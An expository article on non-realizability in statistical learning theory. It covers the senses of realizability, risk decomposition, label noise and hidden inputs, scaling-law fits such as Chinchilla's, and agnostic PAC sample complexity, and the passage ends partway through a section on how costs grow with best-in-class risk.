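# Non-realizability in learning theory: why the true hypothesis is often outside the hypothesis space

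## What does it mean for the truth to lie outside the hypothesis space?

A learning problem is realizable when one of the hypotheses the learner can consider is exactly true, and non-realizable when none of them is. Statisticians call the non-realizable case misspecification. Many guarantees in machine learning and Bayesian statistics fail or weaken in the non-realizable case. "Exactly true" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a problem can be realizable under one meaning but not another.

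*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the basic setting with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict which papayas taste good. Each papaya has an input x (its colour and softness) and a label y, which is 1 if the fruit is tasty and 0 if it is not. Pairs (x, y) turn up in the market according to a probability distribution D, which the newcomer does not know. His training data are papayas he has already tasted, which the theory treats as independent draws from D. He must use them to produce a predictor h, a rule that assigns a label to every possible input.

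A loss function scores each prediction against the label. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor, L(h), is its expected loss on a fresh draw from D, so under zero-one loss it is the probability of a mistake. The learner cannot compute the risk without knowing D, but it can count mistakes on the training data. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the hypothesis with the fewest.

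The hypothesis class H is the set of predictors that the learner can output, and the learner fixes it before seeing any data. For the island's papayas, H might be the set of all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, each predicting "tasty" inside and "not tasty" outside. Experience with other fruit may make that a sensible choice, but it doesn't guarantee that any rectangle separates the tasty papayas from the rest.

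The Bayes risk, the lowest risk any predictor can achieve, does not depend on H. Let p(x) be the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. An optimal predictor chooses the more probable label at each input and is wrong with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs*, derives this risk by averaging that probability over the inputs. The Bayes risk is above zero whenever two papayas of the same colour and softness can differ in taste.

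### Four senses of "realizable"

The strictest demand on the predictions, sense (a), is that some hypothesis in H has zero risk. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), the origin of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, assumes this. It calls a class of programs learnable if an algorithm can, for every target program in the class, find with high probability and in a feasible number of steps a program from the same class that is almost always right. The definition does not cover targets outside the class.

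Whether a hypothesis has zero risk depends on D as well as H, because it may disagree with the true labelling on inputs that never occur and still have zero risk. Some authors also loosen the condition slightly. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, call a distribution realizable when the infimum of the risk over the class is zero, so the class contains hypotheses with risk arbitrarily close to zero but perhaps none with exactly zero. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (2026) gives an example where the two conditions differ. The inputs are whole numbers, every hypothesis is non-zero at only finitely many of them, and the true function is non-zero at infinitely many. If the large numbers are rare enough, hypotheses that match the true function up to a cutoff and are 0 beyond it have risk approaching zero as the cutoff grows, but no hypothesis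 in the class has exactly zero risk. The difference doesn't affect learnability in this example, because a learner that memorizes what it has seen and predicts 0 elsewhere succeeds under either condition.

Sense (b) requires only that some member of H achieve the Bayes risk. Label noise does not prevent this, because the Bayes risk already includes the error that no predictor can avoid.

Sense (c) is about probabilities. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls the model correctly specified when some setting gives the distribution that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. Correct specification is a stricter condition than predicting well. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, point out that the best rule for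 predicting labels may differ considerably from the actual probabilities. Suppose fruit with a certain appearance is tasty 95% of the time, but a model estimates 80%. Both probabilities lead to the prediction "tasty", so the zero-one loss is the same. Under quadratic loss, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the label, the model's expected loss exceeds the minimum by (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225. How strict sense (b) is therefore depends on the loss function. Under quadratic loss, a predictor reaches the Bayes risk only if it gives the true probabilities on all inputs, except possibly a set with probability zero.

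Sense (d) applies to Bayesian learners, particularly those that predict a long sequence of observations from an environment that may respond to what the learner does. Such a learner starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible environments. Realizability now means that the true environment has prior probability above zero, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is stronger than (c). For example, a coin may have an unknown bias, with a prior spread evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. The true bias, say 0.3, is in the model, but its prior probability is zero because it is a single point on a continuum. This usually does no harm in a model with a few parameters. Jewson notes that, under regularity conditions, a correctly specified model still leads the learner's updated probabilities to concentrate around the true parameter. It does matter for theorems whose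 error bounds grow as the prior probability of the truth shrinks, because those bounds are infinite when that probability is zero.

The four senses are partially ordered by implication. Sense (d) implies (c), because any environment with positive prior probability is in the model. Sense (c) implies (b) under zero-one loss if H contains, for each distribution in the model, the predictor that chooses the more probable label. Sense (a) also implies (b), because no predictor can have risk below zero. The relation between (a) and (c) depends on how a hypothesis is interpreted. If h means that the label is h(x) with certainty, (a) and (c) impose the same condition on the labels. If the model allows noise, (c) can hold where (a) fails.

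### Splitting the risk into three parts

Write L_Bayes for the Bayes risk, L* for the lowest risk of any hypothesis in H (the best-in-class risk), and ĥ for the predictor that the learner ends up with. Then, by simple adding and subtracting,

L(ĥ) = L_Bayes + (L* − L_Bayes) + (L(ĥ) − L*).

The first bracket is the approximation error, the added risk from restricting the learner to H. It does not depend on the amount of data. The second is the estimation error, the added risk from choosing a hypothesis in H using a finite sample. For a suitable class, it shrinks as the sample grows. Sense (b) holds when the approximation error is zero (strictly, some hypothesis in H must also attain L*). Sense (a) also requires the Bayes risk to be zero.

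Definitions of "approximation error" vary. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term for all of L*, including the Bayes risk, and mention the other usage in a footnote. Krishnamurthy and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) subtract the Bayes risk. Subtracting it is useful here because enlarging H cannot remove the Bayes risk, and a large L* alone does not show whether the error comes from the choice of H or from the data distribution.

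### A worked example

Let the input x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The clean label is 1 when x lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise. Random noise then flips 5% of the labels, regardless of x. The hypothesis class consists of threshold rules, each of which predicts 1 when x is at least some number t, and 0 otherwise.

The best possible predictor outputs the clean label everywhere and is wrong only when the label has been flipped, so the Bayes risk is L_Bayes = 0.05.

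For any other predictor, let e be the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the clean label. On those inputs it is wrong unless the label has flipped, which makes 95% of the time. On the rest it is wrong 5% of the time. Its risk is therefore

0.95e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.05 + 0.9e.

The risk increases linearly with e, so the flips don't change the ranking of hypotheses. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains why preserving this ranking lets ERM work under random label noise.

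We now find the threshold with the smallest e. If t is below 0.2, the rule wrongly predicts 1 between t and 0.2 and above 0.9, so e = (0.2 − t) + 0.1. If t is between 0.2 and 0.9, the rule wrongly predicts 0 between 0.2 and t and wrongly predicts 1 above 0.9, so e = (t − 0.2) + 0.1. If t is above 0.9, the rule wrongly predicts 0 everywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, so e is at least 0.7. The minimum is e = 0.1, at t = 0.2. The best-in-class risk is therefore 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, and the approximation error is 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09.

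Suppose a learner with limited data chooses t = 0.23. Then e = 0.13 and the risk is 0.167, which splits into 0.05 of Bayes risk, 0.09 of approximation error and 0.027 of estimation error. More data will move the threshold towards 0.2 and reduce the estimation error. The approximation error will stay at 0.09, because any threshold that classifies the middle of the interval correctly misclassifies the top.

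A perfect fit to a small sample is weak evidence that the class contains the truth. The threshold at 0.2 agrees with a random labelled point with probability 0.86, so it agrees with every point in a ten-point sample with probability 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%.

If we replace the thresholds with intervals, so that a hypothesis predicts 1 between two numbers a and b and 0 elsewhere, the class contains the interval from 0.2 to 0.9. This interval has risk 0.05, and the approximation error is zero. Sense (b) now holds, but sense (a) still fails because no function of x can predict a random flip. The threshold class has both of the problems that Vaughan, Lloyd and Mathew (2010) identify in *The Unrealizable Case*: a perfect target may exist but lie outside the class, or the data may contain noise.

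Whether the noise should count against the intervals depends partly on how we define error. Diochnos uses "risk" only for errors against the clean labels and calls the rate of mismatch with the noisy labels the disagreement rate. Under these definitions, the right interval has zero risk, so the problem is realizable in sense (a) despite the noise. This is a natural choice when the flips are clerical errors and the learner's job is to recover the clean label. If the learner has to predict the noisy labels instead, the 5% noise should count as error.

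Senses (c) and (d) involve probabilities, which an interval alone doesn't specify, so each hypothesis also needs a flip rate. The table compares four such models against the same world.

| Model | (a) Zero risk | (b) Bayes risk reached | (c) True distribution in the model | (d) Positive prior on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, any flip rate | No | No | No | No |
| Interval, flip rate fixed at 20% | No | Yes | No | No |
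| Interval, flip rate free, smooth prior over all values | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interval with ends at multiples of 0.1, flip rate a multiple of 1%, every combination given some probability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second model predicts labels as well as possible, but it is misspecified because its label noise is four times the true level. The last model is the smallest of the interval models with a free flip rate, and it satisfies (d) only because the true values happen to be on its grid. If the true interval had ended at 0.87, this model would have failed (b), (c) and (d).

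### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Whether the truth is in the class depends only on H and D, not on the algorithm or the amount of data. The truth is outside the class in the thresholds example, and a faster computer or a larger sample would not change that.

A different problem is that the truth is in the class but the learner cannot find it, sometimes for statistical reasons. If H contains every function from inputs to labels, ERM may return a predictor that repeats the training labels on the training inputs and answers 0 everywhere else, an overfitting rule of the kind that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David construct. In the worked example, this predictor makes no mistakes on the training data but has a risk of 0.68, even though H contains the best possible predictor. The approximation error is zero and the estimation error is 0.63.

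Learning can also fail for computational reasons, as Valiant argued from cryptography. Suppose a code uses a secret key to turn messages into ciphertext, and it withstands an attacker who can choose messages and see their encodings. Then no feasible computation can use those examples to find a program for the encoding function, or even for an approximation of it. But the encoding function is easy to compute, so it belongs to the class of functions that small circuits can compute. If such codes exist, as most cryptographers assume, that class contains functions that no efficient learner can learn. The three-part split of the risk includes this failure in estimation error. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) therefore adds an optimization error, the gap on the training data between the predictor the algorithm returned and the best one it could have returned. A richer class helps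 reduce approximation error, but it does not help a learner that cannot search the class it already has.

The third claim, that the class contains a good enough approximation, can hold even when the class does not contain the truth. This is usually the claim we need in practice. Agnostic learning promises a risk close to L* without assuming realizability, so it is useful to the extent that this claim holds. Kearns and colleagues warn that even the best approximation may have significant error when the target is too complex. Whether an error is significant depends on the purpose. A risk of 0.14 is acceptable if the limit is 0.15 but not if it is 0.10.

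The best threshold's risk also depends on D. This threshold is wrong on 95% of the inputs above 0.9, and its overall risk is tolerable only because those inputs make up a tenth of the total. If almost all inputs were above 0.9, its risk would be near 0.95, even with the same labelling rule and noise. The interval from 0.2 to 0.9 would still have a risk of 0.05 wherever the inputs fell.

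## Why does realizability fail in ordinary machine learning?

The interval from 0.2 to 0.9 was in the hypothesis class by design, but with real data nothing guarantees that the class contains the truth. Kearns and colleagues contrast the assumptions of PAC learning with empirical practice, where people assume little or nothing about the target and search a limited space for the best approximation. The reasons the truth falls outside that space differ in which sense of realizability they violate and in whether a larger class would help.

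### Wrong and ambiguous labels

People write many of the labels that learners train on, and they make mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues audited the test sets of ten popular datasets. They used an algorithm to flag labels that looked wrong, had human reviewers check them, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. On a test set with exactly that error rate, a classifier that always gives the correct answer scores 96.7%, and another classifier can score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Removing or correcting the bad labels did not change the ranking of the models, so the errors affected comparisons between models less than they affected what a perfect score means.

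Some inputs have no single correct label. If a photograph shows a dog chasing a ball, 60% of annotators might label it "dog" and 40% "ball". The best prediction, "dog", is wrong 40% of the time. Realizability therefore fails in sense (a), which requires zero risk, but can still hold in sense (b), which requires only reaching the Bayes risk.

Labelling errors that depend on the input can also make realizability fail in sense (b). In the interval example without the random flips, suppose that annotators mislabel 80% of the inputs between 0.5 and 0.55 and none elsewhere. The best predictor of the recorded labels outputs 0 in that strip, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A single interval cannot leave out a strip in its middle, so the best one still runs from 0.2 to 0.9 and has a risk of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The annotators' errors therefore create an approximation error of 0.03, even though the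 class contains the clean labelling rule.

### Inputs that nobody recorded

A deterministic law looks noisy to a learner that observes only some of the law's inputs. Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when its switch is on and the mains power is working. The switch is on half the time, and the power works 70% of the time, independently of the switch. The learner observes the switch but not the power.

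| Switch (visible) | Power (hidden) | Lamp | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Working | Lit | 0.35 |
| On | Out | Dark | 0.15 |
| Off | Working | Dark | 0.35 |
| Off | Out | Dark | 0.15 |

When the switch is on, the lamp is lit 70% of the time. The best predictor is "lit when the switch is on", with a risk of 0.15. A learner that also observed whether the power was working could reach zero risk. If the power worked only 40% of the time, the best predictor would be "always dark".

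A learner that is missing one input can be reduced to guessing, even when the law it is trying to learn has no randomness. Many hallway lights have a switch at each end and are lit exactly when the two switches are in different positions. If the far switch is up half the time, independently of the near one, then the light is on half the time whatever the position of the near switch, so a learner whose only input is the near switch cannot do better than guess.

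Hidden inputs can also change which hypothesis is best. Kearns and colleagues give an example with two visible variables, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden ones, w₁ and w₂, which are each 1 with probability 0.4, independently. The label is 1 when w₁ and x₁ are both 1, or when w₂ and x₂ are both 1. If only one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.4, so the best prediction is 0. If both are 1, the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the best prediction is 1. The best predictor is therefore "x₁ and x₂", but deleting the hidden variables from the law gives "x₁ or x₂". A designer who knew the form of the law and built the hypothesis class by deleting the hidden variables could leave out the best predictor.

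The same paper shows that, for another simple kind of law, the best predictor can require a description exponentially long in the number of variables. In that construction, a constant prediction does almost as well, because the probabilities are all close to one half.

Language models have hidden inputs too, because they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a limited window of preceding text and have no access to earlier text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that conditioning on more text never increases the entropy of the next token, which is the lowest average log loss any predictor could reach. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) treats the Bayes risk as dependent on the length of the visible context. A longer window can lower that risk, but a larger network with the same window cannot.

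### A form chosen for convenience

The statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that "all models are wrong". His remark applies most directly when people choose a model's form because it is easy to fit or explain. Suppose a car's braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed, and scale both so that the distance is x² for speeds x between 0 and 1. An analyst fits a straight line. If the speeds are uniformly distributed, the line with the lowest expected squared error is x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, or about 0.006. The data have no noise, so the Bayes risk is zero and all of this error is approximation error.

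The average error is small, but the line predicts a negative braking distance at speeds below 1/6. At twice the highest speed in the data it predicts 1.83, but the true distance is 4. More data from the same range would not fix either problem.

Jewson explains why statisticians rarely have a correctly specified model. A prior involves infinitely many probability statements, and nobody has time to elicit them all. It is also hard to model correctly how data arose when they are high-dimensional or come from observation rather than experiment. More flexible models help, but Jewson warns that they can require too much computation or lose the structure and interpretability of a simple model. He adds that even some very complex models can be misspecified.

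### A world that changes while the model stays fixed

Statistical learning theory normally assumes that training examples and future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

Suppose the softness of papayas is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In January, a papaya is tasty if its softness is at least 0.3. By July, the traders have switched to another variety, and the cutoff is 0.5. The class of thresholds contains the exact rule for each month, but a learner that found January's rule has zero risk in January and a risk of 0.2 in July.

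Training on equal numbers of papayas from both months does not solve the problem. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 mislabels 10% of the pooled data, and no other threshold does better. The correct label now depends on the month, which is missing from the inputs. If the month were included, a class with a separate threshold for each month would contain the true rule. But recording the month doesn't help a learner whose data stop before the change.

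### Can a large enough network represent anything?

All these examples use tiny hypothesis classes, and a defender of realizability could reply that a large neural network can represent any function. This reply rests on universal approximation theorems. In a standard version, networks with one hidden layer of the usual kinds of unit can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to within any positive tolerance at every point.

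The tolerance is chosen first, and the required size of the network depends on it, so the theorem does not give a single network that can represent every function.

The braking curve, x², shows the difference. A common type of unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative. With one input and one hidden layer of k such units, a network can use straight lines to join points on the curve at k equal steps from 0 to 1. The largest error in that range is 1/(4k²), which is 0.0025 for ten units and 0.000025 for a hundred. The error is never zero, because no finite number of straight pieces makes a parabola. The networks of all sizes together therefore satisfy Hanneke and Moran's looser version of sense (a), in which the risk only has to come arbitrarily close to zero, but no single network satisfies the strict version. Above x = 1, the last piece continues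 as a straight line and the error grows without limit.

The theorems also do not establish whether training will find the right weights or how much data it would need. A larger network can reduce the error that comes from choosing a model's form for convenience or from systematic annotation mistakes, but it cannot predict random labelling errors, unrecorded inputs or future changes.

Another version of the reply is that large networks often fit their training data perfectly. Such a fit implies little, as Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They replaced the training labels with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. The networks still fitted the training labels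 perfectly. They also tried randomizing each label with some probability. As that probability approached one, the error on new images rose to 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes.

If new labels are also random, every predictor has a risk of 0.9. The trained network therefore reaches the Bayes risk, and sense (b) holds trivially. Sense (a) fails badly, even though the training error is zero.

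The same reasoning applies to ordinary label noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the Bayes risk is q, a predictor with no training errors still has a risk of at least q, so more data does not close the gap between its training error and its risk.

The puzzle in Zhang and colleagues' results is that the same networks predict well when the labels are real. Learning theorists call it benign interpolation when a predictor fits every training point and still has low risk. A perfect fit can therefore be harmless, although the memorizing rule in the previous section also fit perfectly and had a risk of 0.68. Many predictors in a large class fit the training data perfectly, and the risk depends on which one the training algorithm picks. For linear regression with at least as many features as data points, Zhang and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training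 method, picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Many researchers explain benign interpolation by saying that training favors simple predictors of this kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to low risk, so the explanation depends on an unargued assumption. Low error on real images is good evidence that training favors predictors suited to such images, but it is not evidence that any setting of the weights is exactly true.

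### A scaling law as a fitted error decomposition

The useful part of the reply is that approximation error may become small enough not to matter. Scaling laws for language models are an attempt to measure how quickly that happens. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

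N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The paper is best known for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The formula comes from the three-part split of the risk in the previous section. E is the Bayes risk, and A/N^α is the approximation error of the class of transformer networks with N parameters. B/D^β combines estimation error with optimization error, because a single pass of training does not find the best fit even to the data it uses. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the approximation error depends only on N and the last term only on D. They took the power-law shapes from theoretical results about simpler cases, in which both exponents would be about one half. The fitted exponents were lower, at α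 = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and E = 1.69. If the formula is right, approximation error is above zero for every finite N, so no transformer of finite size can represent the true distribution of text exactly.

These coefficients are now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They traced the problems with the published values to the original optimizer stopping too early and to the rounding of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably worsened the fit. Their estimates were α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43 and E = 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03 on E. Putting Chinchilla's own size and training data into both versions, with unrounded values for the 2022 one, gives the following split.

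| Coefficients | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The approximation term hardly changes, but the data term falls by almost half and E rises by 0.12, about four standard errors. The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the part of the loss that better training or a larger network could remove drops from 0.23 to 0.16.

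In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents for both model size and data at one third. Holding the exponents at that value, they fitted only E and the coefficients to the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and found that the formula matched the data well. Both exponents in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit are also close to one third.

### Why E is not a measured Bayes risk

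Hoffmann and colleagues say that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", but E is an estimate of where the loss curve would level off with infinite network size and data. It is typically lower than any observed loss. For example, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, while the best model in its comparison reached 0.638. The paper repeats its calculations using each value as the floor.

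The floor E is often hard to estimate from the data, because a lower floor with a slower decline can look much like a higher floor with a faster one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models from the Pythia family with and without a floor. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit much worse. The worse fit is evidence that the formula should include a floor, but it does not determine the floor's value.

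In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched systematically for all the parameter settings that fit a set of training runs about equally well. In one synthetic example, two fits were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error, but when extended to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75. On four real sets of training runs, the estimates from fits at least as good as the one from the usual Chinchilla procedure differed by factors between 14 and 146. Some of that spread comes from the usual procedure stopping short of the best fit, but the synthetic example shows that better optimization would not always remove it.

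The formula was also chosen for convenience, so it has the braking-distance problem too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted runs grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that mostly extrapolates better. On one full set of runs, its error when extrapolating to larger models was 0.47, compared with 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula. The value of E depends on which formula we choose, so it can't be a direct measurement of a property of text.

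Even a perfectly estimated floor, E, would equal the Bayes risk only if approximation error vanished as the model grew. If some error remains at every size, the fit includes it in E. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) makes this point when comparing two designs for models that handle both images and text. It also cautions that fitting a separate floor for each design can absorb differences within the measured range, so different floors don't establish different entropy limits.

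The Bayes risk of text depends on the visible context and on the source of the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits with an E of 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text.

### Where realizability does hold

Box's remark has exceptions, mostly where someone built the process that generates the data. If a known program produces the data, we can put that program in the hypothesis class, which is why the interval model with a free flip rate in the previous section contained the truth. Researchers often test methods on such data because they can compare the results with the true parameters. Realizability does not make the test easy, however. Mlodozeniec and Frei also fitted a one-variable scaling law to synthetic data with known parameters. The parameter settings that fitted tolerably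 well formed a long curved region, and their predictions spread apart at larger scales.

Realizability also holds when a student network learns from a teacher network of the same architecture, if the teacher has fixed weights and labels every input without noise. The student's hypothesis class contains the true function because the student could have exactly the teacher's weights. Training may still fail to find those weights, or others that compute the same function. Realizability is no longer guaranteed if the student is smaller than the teacher, as it usually is when engineers use this method to compress a model.

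Realizability holds for part of a game with known rules. The rules of chess determine the next position from the current position and the move, so a hypothesis class that includes a correct simulator of the rules contains the truth about that step. But a human opponent's choice among legal moves depends on inputs the learner does not observe, such as what the opponent has studied, and on habits that change from one game to the next.

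## What does it cost to learn when no hypothesis is exactly right?

Agnostic PAC learning guarantees a risk near L*, the best-in-class risk, even when no hypothesis is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the same classes are learnable in the agnostic and realizable cases if we ignore running time. But agnostic learning can require far more data, because its guarantee must hold for every distribution. How much more depends on how L* compares with the accuracy we want.

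### The agnostic promise

An algorithm learns a class H agnostically if, for every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a large enough sample lets it output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor ĥ with

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + ε.

The required sample size may depend on ε and δ but not on D. Here ε is the excess risk we will accept, and δ is the probability we allow of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Realizable PAC learning gives the same guarantee, but only for distributions with L* = 0.

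Kearns and colleagues chose the word "agnostic", whose root means "not known", because the designer of the algorithm no longer assumes that the target has a simple explanation. They still assumed that the examples are independent. Their model builds on a 1992 framework by David Haussler, who had studied the statistical side of the problem, while they were mainly interested in running time. They also separated the class that sets the standard from the class the learner chooses its output from. A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any predictor, but we still compare its risk with L*.

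A learner can meet the agnostic guarantee and still predict badly if the approximation error is large. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example with three inputs, a, b and c. Inputs a and b each appear 40% of the time. The label is 1 in three out of four cases for a, and 0 in three out of four cases for b. Input c appears the other 20% of the time, and its two labels are equally likely. Every hypothesis in the class must give a and b the same label, so it is wrong on 10% of all draws at one of them, 30% at the other and 10% at c. All the hypotheses therefore have a risk of 0.5, while the Bayes risk is 0.3. A learner that ignores its data and picks any hypothesis in the class meets the guarantee with ε = 0, but its predictions are no better than coin flips.

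### Sample sizes for a finite class

For a finite class, we can derive the number of examples that ERM needs in a few lines. Suppose first that some hypothesis is perfect, so that ERM returns a hypothesis with no training mistakes. Call a hypothesis bad if its risk is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets n independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no more than δ when

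n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Without a perfect hypothesis, mistakes no longer eliminate anything, and the learner has to rely on training error as an estimate of risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. For a single hypothesis, the probability that the training error differs from the risk by ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Adding this up over the class gives 2|H|e^(−nε²/2), which is no more than δ when

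n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

If every hypothesis's training error is within ε/2 of its risk, ERM meets the agnostic guarantee. The best hypothesis has a training error of at most L* + ε/2. The hypothesis ERM chooses has a training error no higher than that, so its risk is at most L* + ε.

With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the realizable bound is about 990 examples and the agnostic bound is about 212,000. Class size and confidence level appear inside logarithms in both formulas, so most of the difference comes from replacing 1/ε with 1/ε². Halving ε doubles the realizable bound and quadruples the agnostic one.

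### Why it is hard to compare error rates

When a perfect hypothesis exists, the learner can rule out any hypothesis that makes a mistake. A hypothesis with a risk of 1% makes a mistake about once every hundred examples, so a thousand examples will almost always rule it out. When every hypothesis makes mistakes, the learner has to tell apart error rates that may be nearly equal.

The simplest case has only one possible input and two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". Suppose the label is 1 either 50.5% or 49.5% of the time, and the learner does not know which. The better hypothesis has a risk of 0.495 and the other has a risk of 0.505. ERM picks whichever label is more common in the sample. After n examples, the expected count of the more probable label exceeds n/2 by 0.005n, while the standard deviation of the count is about 0.5√n. The excess grows faster than the standard deviation,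 so ERM becomes more reliable as n increases, and the n needed for a given reliability is proportional to one over the square of the gap between the two risks. By the normal approximation, ERM needs about 54,000 examples to pick the better hypothesis 99% of the time.

No other method can do much better. A standard lemma about biased coins, which Hanneke and Moran use, implies that any method needs at least 12,600 examples to reach 99% confidence here. If the labels had no noise, one example would be enough.

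In this example, the best possible predictor is in the class, and all the difficulty comes from label noise. Learning can also require extra examples without noise, when a fixed rule outside the class determines every label. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. Ben-David and Urner showed in 2014 that if the diameter is infinite, the number of examples needed still grows as 1/ε². The thresholds in the worked example have infinite diameter, because two different thresholds disagree on a whole interval of inputs.

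Fixed labels can be as hard to learn from as noisy ones. If we toss a slightly biased coin once for each of a very large number of inputs and record the result as that input's permanent label, a learner with a modest sample will rarely see the same input twice. It therefore cannot tell these labels from noise, and again has to detect a slight bias.

If the diameter K is finite, memorizing labels can help the learner. Ben-David and Urner's method needed about K/ε examples. By combining memorization with ERM, Ben-David and colleagues reduced this to about K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ and the complexity of the class. They also constructed classes for which this rate is the best possible. A large K can still make the sample size impractical, but the dependence on ε is the same as in the realizable case.

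### Infinite classes

The finite-class bounds give no finite limit for the threshold class, because it has infinitely many members, which makes ln|H| infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting the ways a class can label a sample. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n different points on a line, but thresholds produce only n + 1 of them, one for each place where the labels can switch from 0 to 1.

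The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, which can give a single point either label but cannot label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger one 0. It is 2 for intervals, which cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in order. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labelings of n points when n is at least d. The logarithm of this bound grows only as d ln(n/d), so arguments like those for finite classes work again.

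More refined proofs remove the remaining logarithm. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the optimal sample sizes, up to constant factors, as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. For fixed d and δ, the excess risk after n examples therefore shrinks as 1/n in the realizable case and 1/√n in the agnostic case.

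In the agnostic case, ERM achieves the optimal worst-case rate, even among improper learners. But in the realizable case, some classes force every proper learner, including ERM, to have an extra factor of ln(n/d) in its error rate. An improper learner can avoid this factor, for example by taking a majority vote among three ERM predictors.

ERM can fail when hypotheses may be undefined on some inputs and every undefined prediction counts as a mistake. For example, a linear classifier may give no answer close to its boundary. Zou constructed a different learner that achieves the same agnostic rate for classes of such hypotheses as for ordinary classes.

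### How the cost grows with L*

The two optimal rates leave out the case where the best hypothesis has a small but nonzero risk L*. We should expect a problem with L* = 0.001 to behave much like a realizable one. The training error of a hypothesis with risk L* on n examples has standard deviation √(L*(1 − L*)/n). This shrinks to zero as L* does, so good hypotheses are easier to identify when L* is small.

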